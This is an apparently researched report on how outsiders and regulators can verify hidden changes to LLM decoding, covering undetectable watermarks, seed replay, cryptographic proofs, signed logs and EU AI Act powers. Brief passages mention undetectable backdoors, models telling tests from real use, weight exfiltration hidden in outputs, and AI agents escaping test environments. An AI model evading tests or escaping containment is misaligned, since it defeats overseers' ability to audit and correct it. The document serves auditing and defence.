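To check a text, the key holder recomputes each u and scores the bit as ln(1/u) if it is a 1 and ln(1/(1 − u)) if it is a 0. Unrelated text averages 1 per bit. Watermarked text averages 1 + 0.69H, where H is the bit's entropy, because 1s tend to occur when u is small. The average is 1.69 for a bit that was equally likely to be 0 or 1, and 1 for a bit the model was certain about, which gives no signal.

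The proof relies on the openings not repeating, so that each u comes from a new input to the pseudorandom function. If that function were truly random, the service would be sampling exactly from the model's probabilities and there would be nothing to detect. An auditor who could detect the watermark could therefore distinguish the pseudorandom function from true randomness, which contradicts the cryptographic assumption.

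### What the theorem leaves visible

The theorem applies only to changes that leave the model's answers looking the same. A provider couldn't use it to hide a ban, a lower temperature or a preference for one brand, because each of these changes how often certain words appear, and an auditor with a reference could detect the difference by counting those words.

The protection also depends on the provider keeping the key secret, because anyone who has it can detect the watermark. The definition also assumes the auditor can't use the provider's detector, so it doesn't apply to a regulator who can run the detector on a service's answers, as Anthropic's private preview may allow.

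Some services let users write the start of the model's answer. Christ and colleagues prove that users of such a service can remove any undetectable watermark by generating the text one token at a time, since a single token usually has too little entropy to carry a mark. Users can do this without learning whether the service had a watermark.

A service can also use a secret key to hide changes that customers would notice, by applying them only to certain requests. Srivastava's theorem uses trapdoor one-way functions, which are hard to reverse without a particular secret. If such functions exist, someone with the secret can trigger harmful behaviour on every request in real use, while testers without it have almost no chance of telling the system from a safe one. The proof shows that such a system is possible but gives no evidence that any provider runs one.

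### Are undetectable watermarks practical?

In 2024, Gloaguen and colleagues called the scheme promising but not yet practical. It had not been tested experimentally, and they cited other work suggesting that it generated text too slowly.

Answers would also have to be long for the watermark to be detected. If text averages 2 bits of entropy per token and λ is 128, the first 64 tokens of every answer have no watermark. The published detector requires a score λ standard deviations above chance, which would take an answer of about 145,000 tokens. A provider could lower the threshold to six standard deviations, which would take only about 400 tokens but weaken the guarantee against false positives.

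Gloaguen and colleagues tried a simpler version of the idea, which marks a token only if the few tokens before it were unpredictable enough. Raising the threshold weakened the watermark, but it weakened their fixed-sampling test faster. A provider willing to accept a weaker watermark could therefore already make it harder for outsiders to detect, but would have no proof that every test would fail.

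Golowich and Moitra (2024) later developed an undetectable watermark meant to survive if someone changes, inserts or deletes a constant fraction of the text. But Wang and Shang (2025), in *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata*, judged none of the undetectable schemes practical. They objected that the original scheme doesn't survive edits, and that Golowich and Moitra assume a vocabulary that grows with the key, which real vocabularies don't.

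Wang and Shang offer two schemes. They prove that one is undetectable, but it is purely theoretical. They tested the other, more practical scheme on two small open models, but have no such proof for it. It would probably defeat the test that counts repeated answers, because the number of possible answers to a prompt grows exponentially with their length. Work on image generation is further ahead, and *An Undetectable Watermark for Generative Image Models* reports experiments on Stable Diffusion 2.1.

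These verdicts are less reassuring for auditors than they sound. A watermark that disappears when someone edits the text is of little use for tracing a provider's output across the internet, but it would still work for a provider that only needed to recognise unedited answers and keep the mark hidden from auditors.

### When the provider recognises the auditor

All the tests so far rely on the auditor getting the same service as everyone else, but a provider that recognised an audit could switch an intervention off until the audit was over. Volkswagen evaded emissions tests in a similar way, admitting in 2015 that software in its diesel cars detected when they were being tested. Srivastava also cites research suggesting that language models can tell tests from real use, which could mislead an auditor even if the provider treated everyone alike.

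Auditors may get different treatment by accident too. Ippolito and colleagues point out that a provider may be running an A/B test that gives different users different decoding settings. As described earlier, a run of suspicious requests can also trigger extra safety checks on a whole OpenAI account.

Ordinary-looking prompts are one remedy. The rank-based test by Zhu and colleagues uses them and never repeats one, but it needs the model's weights.

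To look like an ordinary customer, an auditor has to avoid repeating prompts. Without repeats, the auditor can't count the distinct answers to each prompt, which rules out many of the tests that work on closed models.

Even when an auditor's prompts look ordinary, the provider knows who pays for the account and how heavily they use it. Using several accounts helps if an intervention applies only to some customers. If it applies to a share g of accounts, the chance that n randomly chosen accounts all miss it is (1 − g)ⁿ. For a 95 percent chance of including at least one affected account, the auditor needs 59 accounts if g is 5 percent and 299 if it is 1 percent. Even if the auditor sends a million requests from one account, that account still has a 99 percent chance of being outside the affected 1 percent.

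This calculation assumes that the accounts are a random sample of customers. If one university opens 299 accounts in the same week, those accounts may all get the same treatment. Recruiting real customers in different countries would be better but would take time and money. At $20 a month each, 299 subscriptions would cost about $6,000 a month.

Testing an app takes more manual work than testing an API. Gloaguen and colleagues wrote that their tests could easily run in a web interface, but they put off checking the Gemini website for SynthID-Text because producing the data by hand was too tedious. At one answer a minute, the 9,000 answers in their red-green test would take 150 hours.

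### What donated conversations can add

Users can also donate records of their past conversations. If those conversations took place before anyone planned the audit, the provider can't have recognised them as part of it. The records also contain users' actual prompts. Suppose an intervention affects 1 in 10,000 of an auditor's own prompts but 1 in 20 of those from one group of customers. A random sample of 59 requests from that group has a 95 percent chance of including an affected one.

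People rarely send the same prompt many times, so the auditor needs something to compare each donated answer with. The auditor can adapt the ranking idea from Zhu and colleagues' test, without needing the model's weights. The auditor sends each donated prompt 19 times from a separate account, sorts those answers and the donated one by length or some other measure, and notes the donated answer's place. If the donor and the auditor got the same service, the donated answer is equally likely to take any of the 20 places. With 1,000 donated prompts, this would take 19,000 requests. If the donated answers were usually among the shortest, the service probably treated the donor differently.

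No one appears to have published an audit of decoding that works this way, and it would have several problems. The service may have changed since the original conversation, so the auditor should repeat the prompts quickly. The donor's saved preferences or earlier messages can also change an answer for legitimate reasons. Volunteers are not a random sample, because people who already suspect a problem are more likely to donate. Some might also edit their records.

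The largest drawback is the loss of privacy, because conversations can contain medical details, business secrets and the names of people who never agreed to take part. Removing this information protects privacy but may also remove the evidence. If the auditor deletes "Brian Hood" from a prompt, resending the prompt will no longer trigger the filter on that name.

The comparison can also miss an intervention that depends only on the text. If a particular phrase triggers it, every copy of the auditor's prompt triggers it too, and all 20 answers look alike. The auditor would have an affected prompt, which random searching might never have found, but to notice the effect would still need to compare the answers with a reference or with answers to slightly reworded prompts.

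### Is it infeasible to hide decoding?

Ippolito and colleagues concluded nearly the opposite in 2023. After recovering top-k and top-p from generated text, they wrote that it seems "infeasible to hide inference implementation details given black-box access to the system".

The undetectable watermark is a counterexample, because its sampler is an implementation detail that no efficient test can reveal. Ippolito and colleagues also weaken the claim themselves by acknowledging that a service may use different decoding strategies for different prompts or users, or change them over time. A single estimate of k or p would then describe only part of the service, or none of it.

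Their conclusion holds best for interventions that are always on, apply to everyone and have a large effect on prompts the auditor can choose. A fixed top-k is the clearest case, at least on models without hidden reasoning. Strong red-green watermarks and simple word bans are also hard to hide, and auditors can look for them without the model's weights. With a reference to compare against, an auditor can also detect large changes in temperature or top-p and constant preferences for certain words, but can't always prove that decoding caused them.

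Small changes, such as a drop in temperature from 1 to 0.9, are harder for auditors to detect. Auditors will also miss rules that apply only to topics they don't think to try or to customers they can't recruit.

A rare intervention can still matter a great deal to the people it affects. Anthropic expected Fable 5's hidden safeguard to affect very little traffic, but a researcher who spent the day asking about infrastructure for training AI models might have received many weakened answers.

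## What evidence would prove how an output was decoded?

Outsiders can't detect every hidden intervention by sending more queries, but a provider can supply other evidence of how it decoded an answer. It can let a verifier replay the answer from its random seed, release data from inside the model, attach a cryptographic proof, use secure hardware, or keep signed logs. Several of these methods prove less about decoding than they seem to.

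### Replaying an answer from its seed

Token-DiFR, the main method that Karvonen and colleagues propose, repeats the sampler's random draws. The provider generates an answer with a seed that the verifier also knows. The verifier runs the prompt and the answer through a trusted copy of the model in one pass, which gives the logits at every position. This is faster than generating the answer, because the model can process all the positions in parallel. The verifier then uses the seed to recreate the Gumbel noise gᵢ for each token i. Each value is −ln(−ln u), where u is a random number between 0 and 1. At temperature T, the total for a token with logit zᵢ is

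sᵢ = zᵢ + T·gᵢ

The token with the highest total is the one the seed should have produced. The score of the returned token is the gap between that highest total and its own:

score = s(expected token) − s(returned token)

The score is zero if the two tokens are the same. Tokens that the verifier's top-k or top-p would have excluded get a maximum score, which the verifier sets in advance.

The table shows one draw from the three-token example.

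| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Noise from the seed | −0.5 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Total at temperature 1 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 0.3 |
| Total at temperature 0.5 | 1.75 | 1.6 | 0.15 |

An honest service at temperature 1 returns B and scores 0. A service that secretly runs at 0.5 returns A. The verifier, who still assumes temperature 1, scores that answer at 2.2 − 1.5 = 0.7.

The two temperatures would produce different tokens for about 20 percent of seeds. The verifier therefore needs only 14 draws for a 95 percent chance of seeing a mismatch, while telling these temperatures apart by counting answers took about 40 draws. A hidden bias of −1 on A would change about 24 percent of draws.

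Rounding differences cause some mismatches in honest services too, but those mismatches usually have low scores, so the method measures the size of the gap instead of only counting mismatches.

### How well replay works

Karvonen and colleagues tested three open models at temperature 1 with a top-p of 0.95 and a top-k of 50. They report that the provider and verifier chose the same token over 98 percent of the time. In their detailed results, agreement was about 99 percent for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, agreement fell to 97 percent when the provider used an older chip and 95 percent when it used a different engine.

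A high match rate is weak evidence by itself, because at many positions a language model gives one token nearly all the probability. Even with the wrong seed, 76 to 85 percent of tokens matched. The verifier therefore averages the scores over many tokens. The next table gives the AUC (the same measure as AUROC above) for Qwen3-30B-A3B when the honest services used a mix of hardware.

| Hidden change | 100 tokens | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
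|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 0.9999 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Weights stored in 4 bits | 0.978 | 0.9993 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.528 | 0.556 | 0.624 | 0.769 |

The method reliably detected the temperature change within a few thousand tokens on Llama 3.1 8B, but on Qwen3-30B-A3B it did so only when the provider and verifier used the same hardware and engine.

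In the three-token example, if the provider uses a temperature of 1.1 and the verifier assumes 1.0, about 3 percent of tokens differ and no score exceeds 0.18. Rounding can easily produce gaps that large. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, one honest token in 100 scored at least 0.61 when the provider's chip differed from the verifier's. This model sends each token through only some of its parts, so a tiny rounding difference can change which parts it uses.

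A simpler measure, the average negative log-probability of the returned tokens, did detect the temperature change on mixed hardware. It needs no seed, but a dishonest provider can defeat it. On Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers hid 4-bit storage from this measure by lowering the temperature until the average looked normal, though Token-DiFR still detected the change. Text-only comparison tests may have a similar weakness, because many different sets of answers can produce the same average.

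The researchers also simulated a rare fault in which the sampler ignored the logits for 1 percent of tokens and chose at random between the two most likely tokens. On Qwen3-30B-A3B with mixed hardware, averaging all the scores did not reveal the fault. Keeping only the highest 0.01 percent of scores raised the AUC to 1.0 with 10,000 tokens. A verifier looking for rare interventions should therefore examine the largest scores separately.

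They did not test speculative or constrained decoding. For speculative decoding, they suggest that the provider record whether each token was an accepted draft, a replacement or an extra token added after a run of accepted drafts. The verifier would need the drafting model as well as the main one.

### Who chooses the seed

Replay proves much less if the provider can choose the seed. Suppose a model recommends a certain brand in half its answers. A provider that wants to promote the brand can try one seed after another until the answer includes it, which takes two attempts on average. The verifier would still find that every token matches. The provider could add the simplest watermark from the previous section in the same way, by trying seeds until an answer has the right code.

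This is no longer possible if the customer chooses the seed. The undetectable watermark of Christ and colleagues would also fail, because it takes its random numbers from the provider's secret key. A verifier with the weights would see output that looked as if it came from the wrong seed. Their theorem doesn't rule out this kind of detection, because it covers only auditors who can't choose the sampler's random numbers.

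A watermark would cause the same mismatch, even if the provider disclosed that it was using one. To replay a watermarked answer, the verifier would also need the watermark key, which the provider has good reason to keep secret.

### Checks that need no seed

At temperature 0 the formula has no noise, so a verifier with the weights can replay answers without a seed. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues did this for five companies that hosted Llama 3.1 8B, using 2,000 prompts. Groq's answers were close to those of the full-precision model. SiliconFlow's resembled those of an 8-bit copy, which is what the company advertised. The other three companies' answers differed more, and two of those companies used an older prompt template, which probably explains much of the difference.

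A check at temperature 0 can reveal a ban or bias that changes the most likely token. It can't show whether the service applies higher temperatures, top-k or top-p correctly, because decoding at temperature 0 just picks the most likely token. A dishonest provider could also decode correctly only at temperature 0.

The developer of an open model can help by publishing a reference. Moonshot AI did this for Kimi K2 by comparing other vendors' services with its own. According to Karvonen and colleagues, some vendors reached only 61 to 72 percent similarity. The measure was coarse, based on statistics about how the model called external tools. It could reveal that a vendor's service behaved differently, but not whether the cause was the weights, the prompt template or the decoder.

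### Fingerprints from inside the model

A provider can also send data about the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text. In Activation-DiFR, which Karvonen and colleagues developed alongside Token-DiFR, the provider takes a list of thousands of activations, a, and multiplies it by a random matrix P to get a much shorter list:

f = Pa

The verifier runs the same text through a trusted copy of the model, applies the same matrix and measures the distance between the two results. Two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit storage with an AUC above 0.999. The method doesn't need a shared sampling seed.

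The fingerprint shows that the model could have processed the text, but not that its sampler produced it. A provider could write an answer by hand, run the model over it and send fingerprints that match perfectly. If the sampler secretly excludes C in the three-token example, the fingerprints of the remaining answers are still correct, because activations depend on the text so far and not on how the sampler chose it. At false positive rates below 1 percent, the fingerprints detected a temperature of 1.1 no better than chance.

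Combining fingerprints with replay can help identify the cause of a discrepancy. If the fingerprints match but the tokens differ from those the seed should produce, the likely cause is the decoding layer. A dishonest provider could still generate the answer with another model and compute the fingerprints with the advertised one, but it would have to run both.

### Proving a random sample of requests

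Both DiFR methods require the verifier to have the weights. *IMMACULATE* avoids this by having the provider prove a small share of its answers. The auditor first sends requests that look like an ordinary customer's. With every answer, the provider returns a cryptographic hash of the logits it recorded during generation, which prevents it from changing them later. The auditor then asks the provider for proof of some of these answers.

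The provider produces the proof by running the same tokens through a full-precision model it committed to beforehand. The provider must show that the tokens follow from the recorded logits and report how far those logits are from the full-precision ones. For Llama 3 70B, the total variation distance exceeded 0.1 at 0.017 percent of steps in normal service, 1.7 percent with 8-bit arithmetic and 11 percent when a much smaller Llama model replaced it.

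The method assumes a provider that wants to save money or overcharge, and does so on at least 10 percent of requests. If each dishonest answer has only a 1 percent chance of detection, the number of audits needed for a 95 percent chance of catching the provider is

ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.10 × 0.01) ≈ 3,000

For an intervention that affects one request in 10,000, the same formula gives about three million audits. Each proof takes 400 to 900 times as long as generating the answer, so the total computing time is small for 3,000 audits but not for three million. The threat model also excludes interventions that increase the provider's computing costs, such as having a second model rewrite certain answers.

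The experiments tested only 8-bit arithmetic and smaller models. A strong hidden bias should increase the distance between the two sets of logits, but nobody has measured how large the bias would have to be. The provider also picks the seed, so it could try several seeds and keep the answer it prefers.

The paper's abstract describes detection "without trusted hardware", but the prototype ran its proof calculations inside a secure enclave on an Intel processor. Customers would therefore have to trust Intel's hardware unless the provider used a purely cryptographic proof.

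### Cryptographic proofs and their cost

A cryptographic proof lets a verifier check a calculation without repeating it. A zero-knowledge proof does this while revealing nothing about the calculation except that it was done correctly. A provider could use one to show that it ran the advertised model without revealing the weights.

The main obstacle has been the time it takes to compute a proof. Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2024 system, zkLLM, that took 803 seconds to prove a single pass through a 13-billion-parameter model. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) say existing proof systems take hundreds of seconds per query for models with billions of parameters, and propose a check based on sampling that needs less computation.

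The newest figures are much lower. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) generated a proof for a 4,096-token request to the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor, at a cost of 6.4 cents. Generating the proof still took more than 40 times as long as processing the same tokens. The proof is 135 megabytes, and a verifier can check it in 19 seconds on one processor core.

Sable's proof covers every generated token, the stopping rule, and sampling from a seed the provider did not choose. The provider therefore cannot add a hidden bias or secretly change the temperature.

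The system has two large drawbacks. First, the proof describes a version of the model that uses only whole-number arithmetic, because floating-point results vary from run to run. The provider would have to serve this version to its customers, and its most likely token matched the original model's at only 86.3 percent of positions. Second, the proofs are not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would leak a closed model's weights, so the system suits only open models.

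Anthropic's proof system, FlashProve, hides the model's weights. According to Solberg, whose system competes with it, FlashProve doesn't check sampling. By default, each proof checks whether one token was the model's most likely choice. A provider could use it to prove that the right model ran, but not that the sampler followed the advertised settings.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) tries to cover both for closed models that use ordinary floating-point arithmetic. The provider commits to its weights, hidden prompts and sampling rule, then proves a random selection of calculations and token choices from each answer. But under the default settings, a provider can break the sampling rule on just under half of the tokens and still pass. Lowering that threshold to 10 percent makes the proof take about 6.6 times as much computation. Even then, a ban on one name could go undetected, because it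 would usually affect far less than 10 percent of the tokens in an answer.

Song excludes small changes to sampling from the guarantee. The first version also leaves out sampling settings chosen by the customer, which customers would want to verify if the API offered them. The full system is far from commercial scale, since one proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds.

### Secure hardware

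Secure hardware has much lower overhead. It isolates a program from the rest of the machine and signs an attestation, a statement that identifies the code that ran. *IMMACULATE* cites an overhead of about 20 percent on NVIDIA's H100 chip.

An attestation is useful only if someone has inspected the code. If the program includes a list of banned words, the hardware will still produce a valid attestation. The attestation must also cover the configuration files, because a provider could otherwise add such a list after the inspection.

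Customers also have to trust the chip maker. Song notes that the guarantee depends on the manufacturer's signing keys and firmware, and on the chip's resistance to attacks that infer secrets from physical signs such as timing. Only some NVIDIA chips support this kind of protection for large models, so it would not cover a service that runs on Google's TPUs, as Claude partly does.

### Signed logs of decoding settings

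A provider can also record the seed and settings for each answer in a signed log. *Inference Receipts* (2026), from the company Invariant Systems, describes records that tie together the model's identity, the sampling configuration and the output. A signature shows who made the record, and the design reveals later changes to it. But the method assumes the provider recorded the truth.

*Enforcement Attestation Receipts for AI Inference Decisions* (Chueayen, 2026) proposes a standard format for signed receipts. The required fields include a hash of the request, the model's name, the outcome and a list of the policies applied. Such a receipt could show that the provider admitted to applying a filter. But the provider could easily leave a policy off the list, and the signature would still be valid.

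An operator who logs false entries is more likely to be caught if a verifier reruns some of the logged answers. In *EigenAI* (2026), the operator's receipt records the seed and decoding policy, and the system removes the usual rounding differences so that a verifier can require an exact match. In 10,000 runs on two machines with the same type of chip, every logit and token matched. The logits differed slightly between different types of chip, so each type would need its own verifiers.

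*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar arrangement inside a single company. The service logs every input, output, seed and code version, and an isolated server reruns a secret random selection of the logged requests. The system is meant to catch attackers who hide stolen weights in a model's answers, but it would also detect sampling faults. It might have caught Anthropic's top-k bug sooner, if the isolated server had not been running the same faulty code.

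Outsiders would still have to trust the company's account of the results, unless an independent verifier ran the replay or a regulator had the legal power to obtain the log. The Center for Cryptography and Distributed Systems describes CommitLLM, a scheme for open models in which the provider commits to each answer and an auditor can check it later. The scheme is meant to catch altered decoding and later changes to the answer.

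### Who needs the weights, and what happens to filters

Post-hoc filters are harder to verify than the sampler because they often run as separate programs. The table's last column combines published descriptions with inferences from each method's design.

| Method | Who needs the weights | Does it check sampling? | Does it cover post-hoc filters? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published reference, as for Kimi K2 | Developer and vendor | Only indirectly | Only if they change the measured behaviour |
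| Token-DiFR | Provider and verifier | Yes | Detects replaced text |
| Activation-DiFR | Provider and verifier | No | No, if the provider recomputes the fingerprints |
| *IMMACULATE* | Provider | Yes, but the provider picks the seed | Replaced text fails an audit |
| Sable | Provider | Yes | Replaced or shortened text fails |
| FlashProve | Provider | No | Shortened text passes |
| FlashProve-Next | Provider | Only large deviations | Excludes external classifiers |
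| Secure hardware | Provider | If the sampler runs inside | If the filter runs inside |
| Signed log without replay | Provider | No, only records the settings | Only if the provider logs them |

Token-DiFR would usually give high divergence scores to text that a filter inserted, because sampling with the seed would not have produced it. An answer that a filter cut short is harder to spot, since every token in it matches. To check for this, the verifier can calculate which token should have come next. If that token isn't the marker that ends an answer, and the answer hadn't reached its length limit, something after the sampler probably cut it short.

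If a filter blocks the whole answer, the verifier has nothing to replay. It can use the seed to generate the missing answer, but a single different token can change everything after it. If each token has a 99 percent chance of matching, there is only about a 37 percent chance that the first 100 all match. The opening may still show whether the model was about to refuse or had started to answer.

None of this reveals the filter's rules. Song suggests that a provider could make a separate commitment to each external classifier. A verifier could then check that the provider had used the same classifier for every customer, without learning what it blocks.

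## What can regulators demand beyond API access?

Most of the methods in the last section need the provider's cooperation, which a regulator may have the legal power to compel. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that a thorough audit requires more than queries. One reason, which applies directly to decoding, is that engineers usually trace a fault by examining the parts of a system separately, but an auditor who can only send queries can't separate an input or output filter from the model behind it.

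Suppose an auditor wants to know whether an output filter blocks a particular sentence. Through the API, the auditor first has to get the model to write it. If the model does so in one answer out of 20, each test takes 20 requests on average, and some refusals may come from the model's training rather than the filter. An auditor with direct access to the filter can submit the sentence once and see whether the filter blocks it.

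### Weights, code and configuration

Casper and colleagues distinguish several kinds of access. Grey-box access gives an auditor some internal information, such as token probabilities. White-box access adds the weights, the activations and the ability to retrain the model. "Outside-the-box" access covers source code, documentation, deployment details and the company's own test results.

For auditing decoding, the code and configuration files matter more than the weights, because they would usually contain the sampling settings and lists of banned words. A model's weights are the same whether the provider samples at temperature 1 or 0.5, and whether or not it bans a name. An auditor who received only the weights would therefore have an excellent reference but no direct view of the decoding layer.

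These files could also reveal rules that queries would miss, such as those that affect very few prompts or apply only to customers with a special contract.

An auditor who reads the code still has to test many of the filters, because they are neural networks whose code shows where they run but not what they block. A provider could also show the auditor one version of the code and run another.

Providers worry that this kind of access will leak their secrets. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could either run their analyses on the provider's servers, so that the weights never leave, or work at the provider's offices. They point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors to visit nuclear facilities. Confidentiality contracts and rules on conflicts of interest, both common in financial auditing, would also discourage leaks.

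They also describe an arrangement in which auditors develop tests on a mock version of the model, and the company then runs those tests on the real one. This could work well for decoding, because a provider could give auditors its serving software with a small open model in place of its own.

### The case for ordinary queries

Cen and Alur (2024) argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that black-box access is the minimum an auditor needs. An auditor can't work out exactly how the finished system behaves from its training data or a description of its architecture, but can measure that directly with queries. Auditors can also use the same test on different systems, and keep using it after a company redesigns one. Cen and Alur accept that black-box access isn't always enough, partly because it doesn't reveal a developer's intentions.

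Anthropic's faults of August 2025 support this argument. Its engineers had the weights, the code and the deployment records, yet they removed a workaround without realising it was hiding a bug in the top-k search. An inspector reading the same code could easily have concluded that the search returned the most likely tokens, as intended.

Queries are also cheap and quick. Tests such as FLIPS, which Richardeau and colleagues designed for regulators, don't require the provider's consent, and a provider that doesn't know about an audit can't delay it or limit its scope.

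Cen and Alur go too far, however, when they call the results of black-box audits "guaranteed to be faithful" to the system's behaviour in practice. This is true only if the auditor gets the same service as other customers.

How much access a regulator needs also depends on what it has to prove. If a service gives dangerous advice, a regulator may be able to act on the answers alone, whichever component produced them. To prove that a company deliberately broke a promise not to alter its model's output, the regulator needs code and records.

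Cen and Alur also connect statistical tests with the legal burden of proof. In most of the tests described so far, a service is presumed honest until the auditor shows otherwise. This gives a provider little reason to help the auditor, because weak evidence leaves the presumption in place. A regulator could reverse the burden by presuming that a service breaks the rules until the evidence shows that it doesn't.

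For decoding, a reversed test would need a tolerance, because no finite number of queries can show that a provider never intervenes. For example, the null hypothesis could be that the provider alters at least 1 in 10,000 answers. To reject it, the auditor would need about 30,000 random requests without an altered answer. A provider that bore the burden of proof would have a reason to help the auditor by offering logs or seeds.

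### What the EU AI Act lets the Commission require

The EU's AI Act requires companies that develop general-purpose AI models to keep technical documentation and give it to the European Commission's AI Office on request (Article 53). Article 91 lets the Commission, acting through the AI Office, request that documentation or "any additional information that is necessary" to assess compliance (as reproduced in Springlex, *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information*, 2024). This could include a list of logit processors, default sampling settings and filters, if the Commission can connect them to a duty under the Act.

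According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the AI Office can evaluate a model if the information it gathered under Article 91 is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, which are roughly dangers of large-scale harm from the most capable models. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Commission can then request access to the model through an API or by other technical means, including source code.

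The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July, lists what this access can include: the source code, the weights, the hosting infrastructure, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state during use. Evaluators' access can match that of the company's own employees. The list doesn't mention decoding, but an evaluator with these permissions could read the sampler's code, record the logits before and after each processor, and repeat a request with a filter switched off.

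Under the regulation, the Commission can also require a company to disable logging that would track the evaluators. But the company will still know about the evaluation, because the request for access must state its purpose, so the company could prepare a clean copy of the service for the evaluators. To check for this, they could send the same prompts through ordinary customer accounts and compare the answers using the test by Gao and colleagues.

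Article 78 requires the Commission to protect trade secrets, including source code, and to request only the data it strictly needs. The implementing regulation extends these confidentiality duties to the outside experts the Commission appoints. When judging an expert's independence, the Commission must consider any contracts the expert has had with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months. Under the confidentiality rules, the Commission could find a hidden logit processor without customers ever learning how it worked.

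These powers have two important gaps. First, secretly changing a sampler is not in itself an offence under these provisions. The Commission would need to link the change to one of the company's duties or to a systemic risk. That link would be easier to show for a missing biology filter than for a sampling temperature of 0.9.

Second, the Act uses "provider" for the company that develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. Hosting companies ran the 31 Llama endpoints that Gao and colleagues tested, but Meta developed the models. Articles 91 and 92 would therefore cover Meta, but probably not a hosting company with a faulty sampler.

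### Do the documentation duties cover decoding?

The Act's annexes list what the technical documentation must contain for every general-purpose model, including the architecture, the number of parameters, the format of inputs and outputs, and information about training. Sampling settings and logit processors are not on the list. For models with systemic risk, the developer must also describe, where applicable, how the system's software components fit together. That description could mention a filter, but a company could probably describe those components without disclosing a temperature or a list of banned words.

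The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that companies can follow to show compliance, is more explicit about filters. It lists monitoring and filtering inputs and outputs as an example of a safety measure. A company that relied on a filter to stop its model from helping with biological weapons would therefore probably describe that filter to the AI Office. The code's documentation form has no entry for sampling settings.

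Companies also have to keep their documentation up to date after release. Under the code, they must update their safety report if a material change undermines its conclusions. Removing the biology filter would probably count as such a change, but slightly lowering the temperature or banning a politician's name probably wouldn't. The AI Office might therefore learn of those two changes only if it asked.

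### What the Commission has asked since August 2026

The duties in Article 53 have applied since August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information and access, require corrective measures, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

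The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August and describes two sets of requests. One concerned security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

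On 6 November the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had escaped from test environments. It asked how many incidents had happened, which models had caused them and how the companies had changed their practices (Diário de Notícias, *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

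None of these accounts mentions sampling settings or logit processors. They only summarise the requests, so the questions on security and monitoring could include some about filters.

ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, told journalists in Lisbon that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press and that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. Any request for information is limited by what the company knows. On 26 August 2025, just after the decoding faults began, Anthropic could truthfully have told a regulator that it knew of no problem with its sampler.

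Requests can also be too slow to catch a temporary fault. The top-k bug on Haiku 3.5 lasted about ten days, but when Virkkunen spoke on 9 November, the AI Office was still analysing the replies to its August requests, about 11 weeks after the date Mätzler gave for them.

The Commission does not appear to have opened an evaluation under Article 92 by late November. According to Uuk, an open letter from civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament urged EU leaders to follow up the requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines. The letter also called for the capacity to verify companies' claims, because the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves.

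Regulators may lack capacity. At the European Commission's AI Office, 40 of 140 staff members work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The Commission is building secure test environments to examine advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

Mätzler reports that the AI Office has also launched a whistleblower tool. This could be the best way to find a well-hidden intervention, since someone at the company must have written the code for it.

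### The duty to mark AI-generated text

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act gives providers a reason to change decoding. It requires companies whose AI systems generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable format, so that others can detect that it came from AI. The duty began on 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). This deadline may explain why Anthropic extended its watermark to three older models on 3 November.

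An image file can carry a mark in its metadata, but plain text loses its metadata when someone copies it. To survive copying, the mark has to be in the characters or the choice of words, and a provider can control the choice of words by changing the sampler. The Act requires a mark but doesn't prescribe a decoding change or any other method. Anthropic and OpenAI both cited the Act as a reason for watermarking text.

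The Commission published a voluntary code on marking in June 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026) explains that one part covers companies that offer generative systems and the other covers those that use them. The final text drops some of the first draft's prescriptions but adds technical detail, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026).

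Article 50(2) also exempts some systems, including those that assist with standard editing or don't substantially alter what the user supplied. An auditor therefore can't assume that every answer from a watermarked service carries the mark. The exemptions could also give a provider a reason not to mark copied text, which is one of the explanations Desyatirikov considered for the failed tests on Claude.

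The duty makes other interventions harder to find. If a replay test fails, a dishonest provider could blame the watermark for a mismatch that a hidden bias caused. A regulator with the key, the weights and the seeds could check that explanation. An outside auditor would usually have to accept it or look for other evidence.

### US laws and procurement rules

US state laws on advanced AI focus on catastrophic risks. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing these risks and a report on each new or substantially modified frontier model. They must report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, and may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The law also protects certain employees who report serious dangers.

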